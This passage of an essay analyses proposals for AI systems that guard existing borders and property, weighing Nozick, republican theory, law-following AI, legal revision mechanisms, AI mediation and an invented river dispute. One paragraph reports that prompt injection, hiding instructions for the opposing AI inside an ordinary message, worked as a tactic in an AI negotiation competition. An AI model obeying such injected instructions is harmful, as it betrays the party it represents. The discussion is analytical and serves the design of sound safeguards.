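Neyman takes the name "night watchman" from a political idea that the American philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. One participant in the forum debates urged enthusiasts for boundaries to read Nozick and philosophers in the republican tradition before reinventing their theories. Both Nozick's theory and the republican ones create difficulties for a system that only guards what people already have.

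In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. On his theory, a person is entitled to something only if its history is just, so holding it now is not enough. He judged that history by three principles. The first covers how people may acquire things that nobody owns, and the second covers how they may transfer what they own, for example by gift or sale. The third, rectification, covers what to do when somebody has violated either of the first two.

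Nozick never worked out the third principle in detail. He thought applying it would require estimating what would have happened without the injustice, which is difficult for one theft and almost impossible for centuries of conquest. As a rough substitute, he considered organizing society to benefit whichever group was worst off, since it was likely to include victims of past injustice and their descendants. He accepted that correcting past wrongs might temporarily require a state more extensive than the minimal one.

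The AI proposals include Nozick's watchman but not his principle of rectification, so they lack his reason for protecting property. Under Nozick's theory, a watchman that guards stolen land is not enforcing just holdings. The theory supports Bolivia's complaint much better than the law does, because Nozick would ask how Chile got the coast in 1879, whatever the 1904 treaty said. But it could also support endless claims about older wars, the danger that led Hunter Miller to oppose a standing promise of readjustment in 1919. Rectification needs a limit on how far back claims can reach, and Nozick did not supply one.

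Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit define freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you whenever they like. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference but is still not free, because the master could change his mind. A test for boundary violations alone would find nothing wrong during those years, at least if the slavery began before the system began operating.

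The watchman raises the same worry, because it could overpower every government on Earth, including the ones it treats well. Neyman wants its builders to agree on its duties in public and let one another verify its training, which would reduce the danger. Republicans would also want the people under its power to be able to challenge its decisions. Their argument does not always favour claimants, because a ban on force frees small states from domination by their neighbours, and a revision procedure that a great power could manipulate would bring that domination back.

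### AI that follows the law

In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad, another reader suggested that designers could make AI systems "match current legally protected boundaries" instead of trying to derive boundaries from mathematics, since property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on local law and custom.

Legal scholars have developed a related idea in much more detail. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they serve tell them to. Their main worry was that officials might use obedient machines to do what human staff would refuse.

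Within a country, law has one large advantage over a Markov blanket because people already have a procedure for changing it. If a legislature reforms land ownership, a law-following system's duties change on the same day. British laws of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries helped many Irish tenants buy their farms from their landlords. A system trained to protect the property boundaries of 1880 might have treated these reforms as a violation, but a law-following one would have protected the new owners.

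The gap would also remain between countries, because no legislature can move a border between two states. National laws also contradict each other. Russia's constitution has listed the Donetsk region as Russian since 2022, while Ukraine's constitution lists it as Ukrainian. A system that followed national law would back the claim of whichever country deployed it, and one that followed international law would back Ukraine's claim but could offer Bolivia nothing new.

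Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses legitimate authority more broadly. It tells the models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and suggests asking whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether people are acting openly. These questions are better suited to a new seizure of power than to an old holding, because an elected government that answers to its courts can pass all three while keeping land that its predecessors conquered.

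### davidad's program in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded davidad to develop his approach in a program called Safeguarded AI. The program has since moved away from a system that guards boundaries. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he dropped plans to fund a team to build specialised AI for the program and put more effort into mathematical tools for checking what AI systems produce. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (April 2026) announced that he had handed the program to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. He stayed on as a technical adviser.

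*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out the new plan, which runs until the end of 2027 and focuses first on cybersecurity. It contains no rule about the boundaries of people or states. Under the original program, the hope was for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety. Ammann now thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time.

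The revised plan still has the problem of the starting point. Ammann mentions, as an example, a safety requirement that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That is sensible for a power grid, but for disputed land, doing nothing means leaving it with the current holder. Anyone proposing to return the land would have to show that returning it was safe, while the holder would not have to show that keeping it was.

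The program includes open research questions about how people affected by a safety requirement could influence it. These cover ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences, and institutions that would let people contest how others use the technology. Bargaining methods also have to assume what each party gets if talks fail. If each party would keep what it now holds, the current holder starts with the same advantage as before.

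Davidad has become more optimistic about AI and less optimistic about governments. His original plan assumed that the world would coordinate on safe AI, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, about an interview with him, reports that he no longer expects this. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will prove their trustworthiness to one another and form a defensive coalition against the rest. In a January 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour in *Dialogue*, davidad argued that the leading models had grasped what it means to be good instead of merely imitating human values. Alfour replied that nobody had yet discovered such a concept.

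If davidad is right, AI systems may not need a crude rule about boundaries, because they could judge whether a given holding is just. But parties would still need a way to bring a case, and someone would need the authority to decide it when the holder objects. A coalition to defend people against dangerous AI would also have to decide which governments' borders it was defending. Even if good systems agree with one another, as davidad hopes, a claimant would need a way to ask them to reconsider.

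## What a revision procedure for boundary-preserving AI would have to contain

The League gave claimants a weak revision procedure, but it also enforced existing boundaries weakly, which helped some of them. Turkey won agreement to remilitarise the Straits at Montreux in 1936 partly because it might well have fortified them without permission. If an AI system had been guarding the demilitarised zone, the other parties would have had less reason to agree. A system that enforced boundaries reliably would therefore need a better revision procedure than Article 19, because claimants would have fewer ways around a refusal.

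### Boundaries that moved because people ignored them

In April 1932 several hundred walkers trespassed on Kinder Scout, a moor in northern England that its owners kept for shooting grouse. Five of them went to prison, but the trespass became a famous episode in a campaign that led to national parks in 1949 and a legal right to walk on open country in 2000. On the American frontier, settlers occupied public land without permission, and in 1841 Congress let many of them buy it cheaply.

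The legal scholars Peñalver and Katyal call such people "property outlaws". Some are "acquisitive" and take property to use it, while others are "expressive" and break the law to make a point. They argue that both kinds have at times brought about useful changes in who owns what. But the American settlers are an awkward example, because much of the land they occupied had recently belonged to Native Americans. People can move a boundary by ignoring it only if the authorities give way, which they do much more readily for some people than for others.

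Human enforcement leaves room for this because it is expensive. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, no agency can pursue every violation, so officials choose whom to pursue, and their choices may be biased. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest infraction. Such "perfect enforcement" could end civil disobedience and obstruct law reform, and it would give unprecedented power to the people who controlled the agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns of new problems if AI systems never resist the law or challenge entrenched interpretations of it.

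Most lawbreakers are not reformers, however. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, observes that they mostly commit crimes such as fraud, theft and bribery, and leave others to suffer the consequences. The same is probably true of armies that cross borders. Reliable enforcement would therefore do a lot of good at first, but harm would build up slowly as circumstances changed around fixed boundaries.

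### How domestic law changes title without the owner's agreement

Most countries enforce property rights far more reliably than anyone enforces borders, and they can also change who owns what. A legislature can rewrite the general rules, as the British Parliament did for Irish tenants, and a government can take a particular plot for a road or railway if it pays compensation.

Fennell, in *Property Attachments*, distinguishes a veto from a price, using terms Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. Under a "property rule", an owner can refuse any offer. Under a "liability rule", someone else can take the property against the owner's will by paying for it. International law protects borders almost entirely by a property rule. The veto does most damage when a buyer needs one particular plot, for example to complete a path across several properties. Each owner can then hold out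 for most of the gain, and the parties may haggle for years or never agree. Bolivia faces this problem in Arica, where it would need the consent of both Chile and Peru.

Adverse possession lets a long-term occupier become the owner. In England and Wales, somebody who has occupied registered land for ten years can apply for title. The registry tells the existing owner, who can usually block the application by objecting but must then remove the occupier within two years. International law has a weak equivalent. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that sovereignty over Pedra Branca, a tiny island, had passed to Singapore because Singapore had acted as its owner for decades and Malaysia had not objected. But an AI system that stopped every trespass on the first day would prevent the long possession that a court could otherwise recognise.

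Bankruptcy law can override a creditor's right to be paid. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a class of creditors accepts a reorganisation plan if its supporters make up more than half of those voting and hold at least two thirds of the debt voted. The plan then binds the rest of the class, provided each creditor gets at least what they would have received in a liquidation. No court can do this for a state's debts, let alone for its borders.

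Governments have accepted more flexibility over trade. In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc examines exceptions that let governments lawfully break a commitment when something unexpected happens. He treats a treaty as an incomplete contract, because nobody can foresee every emergency. Exceptions are meant to separate real need from abuse and to stop the damage from spreading. Pelc thinks they can do little to control how a government behaves during the emergency. In *What would E.H. Carr say?* (2016), he connects the subject with Carr, noting that Carr regarded war as an inefficient way to reallocate resources and complained that states had no "effective international machinery" for peaceful change.

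Trade law's main escape clause, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, lets a government restrict imports that seriously injure its producers, but its trading partners may then withdraw concessions of equal value. Article XXVIII lets a member reopen a tariff commitment every three years and, if talks fail, change it anyway, subject to the same response. Both articles are liability rules, under which a state may depart from a commitment if it accepts an equivalent loss. They work because a government can easily reverse a tariff and its partners can respond in kind. Neither condition holds when a province changes hands.

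In *Making and Bending International Rules*, Pelc also discusses the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's "Law of Constant Protection", which says that governments that give up one way of protecting their producers find another. Pelc notes that Bhagwati himself doubted that the evidence supported it. If something like it held for territory, claimants who could no longer use force might turn to cyberattacks, trade boycotts or funding unrest across the border.

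### Design choices and the failures behind them

Since none of the AI proposals includes a revision procedure, the requirements below are inferences from what went wrong in earlier ones.

Only governments could invoke Article 19, and only they can sue in the International Court of Justice, so the Chagossians and the people of Bakassi had to rely on governments with other interests. People who live in a disputed area, or whose families were expelled from it, should be able to bring a claim themselves if enough of them sign it. The holder's own minister should not control whether the question is opened, as a minister does with the Northern Ireland poll. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad hopes that boundaries might identify the people whom an AI system must treat as players, and so help stop it from excluding humans from cooperation. Letting people bring claims would serve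 the same aim, because those who cannot bring one have little standing as players.

The permitted grounds for revision matter as much as who can use them. Article 19's grounds were of little use to Bolivia but suited states that could threaten world peace. It would be fairer to ask how the holder got the land, what harm the boundary does now and what the inhabitants want. Claims about old wrongs need a time limit, but people should still be able to bring claims about present harm after it has passed.

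Vetoes hampered both the League and the Security Council, so neither party to a dispute should have a vote on its outcome, and no fixed group of states should be able to block it. Judges whom states had approved before the dispute arose could decide by a two-thirds majority. The AI system should not decide the case itself, because whoever trained it would then control both the protection of borders and the decisions to change them.

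States would have to promise in advance to accept the result, as the four powers did over Italy's colonies, because advice was not enough. Cecil's draft of January 1919 would have put pressure on holders only where the claimant was strong enough to attack. A boundary-preserving AI could stop guarding the old line and start guarding the new one without letting an army cross either, so the claimant's military strength would make no difference. But a system that could only block attacks could not remove officials who refused to leave. The system would also have to keep protecting the settlement, which nobody did for Eritrea after 1952.

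A holder that loses land or rights should be compensated, but money should not settle who governs people. The residents of Alexandretta, Bakassi and the Chagos Islands had no vote on their transfer. A transfer of inhabited land should need the inhabitants' approval, and they should be able to keep their nationality. But the holder may intimidate voters. In 1926 the American general preparing the plebiscite in Tacna and Arica concluded that Chilean intimidation had made a fair vote impossible. Deciding who should vote is also often hard, because a holder can drive residents out and move its own people in. The electorate should therefore include those driven out and perhaps exclude recent settlers, though excluding settlers becomes harsher once their children have grown up there.

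Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Denmark in 2026 both negotiated under threat. The judges should suspend a claim while the claimant's government threatens force or economic punishment to obtain the territory. They should not suspend it because of violence the claimant does not control, since anyone who wanted the claim to fail could then halt it by planting a bomb. Governments that hold disputed territory can use threats too, and one that jails petitioners should lose any right to delay the case.

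The AI system also has to recognise when a boundary has lawfully moved. In Davidad's example, an overzealous protector stops a surgeon because it cannot recognise the patient's consent, but a system that believed every claim of consent could be fooled by a forged form. The AI should accept a change only when the body with authority to decide has issued a signed, public order that several independent institutions can verify, and a waiting period has passed. It should not accept an argument for moving the border, however good, in place of these conditions.

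Attackers already know how to manipulate AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. One effective tactic was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the other side's AI in an apparently normal message. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now long out of date, but an AI guarding a national border would attract far more skilful attackers.

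A system trained to defend a list of boundaries might treat an amendment to the list as an attack. AI safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction from the people entitled to give it. A boundary-preserving system would need to be corrigible about the boundaries themselves.

### Mediation by AI

A procedure would work better if fewer disputes reached the judges. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that won this simulated election, then revised it after the members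 criticised it.

The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Groups became less divided after discussion through the machine, but not after exchanging views directly. These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The human mediators were participants with some training, and nobody stood to lose a home or a river by agreeing.

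A follow-up by the same team, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that the machine gave minority views too much weight after processing the critiques. It also warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. In a border dispute, those may be the people whose wishes matter most. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's philosophical objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation. For a claimant, the practical worry is that a statement everybody can endorse may leave out the claim.

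Quarrels over a purchase are closer to a territorial dispute, because each side thinks the other has wronged it. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play a seller whose customer, played by an AI, was angry about a basketball jersey. AI mediators calmed the sellers and suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of their opportunities, compared with 7 percent for human mediators, who were online workers without professional training. Yet 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator ended in a walkout, compared with 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one, differences that could easily be due to chance. Mediation might have improved the terms Chile offered Bolivia, but the study gives little reason to think it would have kept Chile negotiating.

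### Mass bargaining, self-assessed prices and review dates

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little enough time and money, people could settle many conflicts over rights by private deals. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that AI agents could make this possible by negotiating with millions of others on each person's behalf. Neighbours facing a developer could pool their agents in a club that made one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who demanded an absurd price might have to pay a regular fee based on that price.

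AI agents can already negotiate real deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of its model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trials, the company gave some people a stronger model than others. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. A poor claimant who can afford only a weaker agent might likewise get worse terms from a rich holder of territory without noticing.

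Other experiments found weaknesses that would also tend to help holders. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents understood what the other side wanted but made agreements that largely followed the opening offers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Imas and Krishnan, in *Will money still exist in the agentic*, asked agents to barter goods. Fewer than half succeeded once there were 8 to 12 of them, though all succeeded on an exchange that used money.

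Better models may overcome many of these problems, but not all of them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) points out that when each side has private information, no bargaining method can be fully efficient and also make honesty each side's best strategy. Krier acknowledges that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Bargaining also starts from existing rights, so a claimant has to buy what it believes the holder stole.

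Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, would weaken the owner's position. Owners would name a price for their property, pay a yearly tax of probably 5 to 10 percent of that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered it. A higher price would make a forced sale less likely but raise the tax. Taiwan tried something similar between 1954 and 1977, when it used owners' valuations to set both their tax and their compensation if the government took their land. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, found that most owners declared less than the market value, mainly because the government was unlikely to take their land. Letting anyone buy at the declared price would correct that, but Fennell objects that it would also break up things that belong together. A family could lose its home halfway through a child's schooling, and a house might be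 worth much less after a developer had bought the ones around it.

Self-assessed prices would be dangerous for inhabited territory. A poor state could not afford the tax on a price high enough to keep rich buyers away, and a hostile neighbour could buy a line of fortifications. Such prices might suit fishing quotas or spare water, if states first set aside what their people need to live.

Fixed review dates let a claimant get a hearing without creating a crisis. The UN Charter set a ten-year date for considering its own revision, but this achieved nothing because states faced no consequence for letting the date pass. The deadline in the Columbia River Treaty between the United States and Canada was more effective. The treaty's flood-control terms were due to change automatically in September 2024, and the two governments, which had been negotiating since 2018, announced an agreement in principle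 that July. One case proves little, but it suggests that a review date needs a consequence the holder wants to avoid.

### Capture and insecurity

Hunter Miller's 1919 objection applies to any such procedure, because people may never accept a boundary they can always reopen. Holders would also have less reason to invest. Once a country has built a dam, its neighbour can demand better terms because the dam can't be moved, a problem economists call hold-up. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that even a contract designed to protect such an investment failed if the two AI agents could renegotiate it.

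An interested party may also capture the procedure. Scholars disagree about whether officials who take private land try to keep compensation low or pay whatever serves their political interests. *Empire Building and Fiscal Illusion?* (Chang 2009) tests these competing accounts. A great power that controlled the appointment of judges could use a court order to take land that the AI would have stopped it from taking by force.

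But a boundary-preserving AI without a revision procedure is open to capture too. Whoever chose its starting date and its list of boundaries would have decided every dispute in advance, and nobody could appeal. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one. A revision procedure will look bad beside perfectly secure and just borders, but no available arrangement provides those.

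Designers can reduce the insecurity by limiting repeat claims, fully compensating investments made in good faith and requiring residents to approve any transfer of their land. These protections would considerably reduce what claimants could gain. The people who now live on Bolivia's former coast would almost certainly vote to stay in Chile, so Bolivia could hope at most for port rights or an uninhabited corridor. Capture is harder to prevent because no design can make the strongest states accept judges they do not control. Those states might first accept independent judges for disputes over rights such as water, where mistakes are easier to correct.

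### An invented dispute over water

Suppose two countries, Orvan and Kesh, share a river that carries 100 units of water a year. In 1931, a colonial ruler signed a treaty on Kesh's behalf that gave 80 units to Orvan, which lies downstream, and 20 to Kesh. Kesh used to take a little extra in dry years, and Orvan put up with it. Now an AI system operates the dams and enforces the treaty exactly. Kesh wants 30 more units, but Orvan has a much stronger army and refuses to talk.

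The rules require signatures from 5 percent of the million adults in Kesh's part of the basin, and 60,000 sign. The signers argue that nobody consulted Kesh in 1931 and that its towns are short of water. When a Kesh minister threatens to blow up an Orvan canal, the judges suspend the claim until the government withdraws the threat. An AI mediator then spends six months proposing exchanges, but Orvan walks out.

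The case goes to nine judges from a list that both countries approved years earlier. None is a citizen of either country, and six must agree. Their experts find that Orvan uses its least valuable 15 units to grow fodder and earns 2 million a year from each. Each would be worth 6 million in Kesh. The next 15 units water Orvan's orchards and earn 7 million each, but would be worth only 4 million each in Kesh. The judges therefore transfer 15 units and reject the rest of the claim.

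Kesh gains 90 million a year and Orvan's farmers lose 30 million, so the two countries together are 60 million better off. The judges set compensation at 36 million a year, which is the farmers' loss plus 20 percent for anything the experts missed. They could make Kesh pay all of it, but Kesh would then be paying for water it never agreed to give up, so they could instead charge half to Orvan's government, which has benefited from the treaty.

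| Yearly result | Kesh pays all the compensation | Orvan's government pays half |
|---|---|---|
| Water for Kesh and Orvan | 35 and 65 units | 35 and 65 units |
| Kesh | +54 million | +72 million |
| Orvan's farmers | +6 million | +6 million |
| Orvan's government | 0 | −18 million |
| Total | +60 million | +60 million |

The AI system checks the judges' signatures with two independent registries and waits 90 days. During that time it receives a message in the court's name awarding Kesh 50 units, which it ignores because the message has no valid signatures. It then moves 5 units a year for three years. If Orvan's engineers try to force the dams open and take the water back, it stops them, just as it used to stop Kesh from taking more. Nobody can bring another claim to the same water for 15 years.

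Kesh could not have won this water by threatening war. If it had been the stronger country, it would still have received 15 units. The farmers get money but no vote, because none of them changes country. If Kesh had claimed the valley where they live, the transfer would have needed their approval, and they would probably have refused.

A self-assessed price could also have transferred the water. With interest and the tax both at 5 percent, Kesh could afford to offer up to 60 million for each unit, or 900 million for all 15. To keep them, Orvan would have to declare a price of at least 900 million and pay 45 million a year in tax on water that earns it 30 million. Orvan would sell, but Kesh might be unable to borrow 900 million, and a richer neighbour could buy the water instead. Under the judges' order, Kesh pays at most 36 million of the 90 million it gains each year.

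The order depends heavily on the experts' figures. Orvan has a strong incentive to report that its fodder earns 7 million a unit, and if the experts believed it, Kesh would get nothing.
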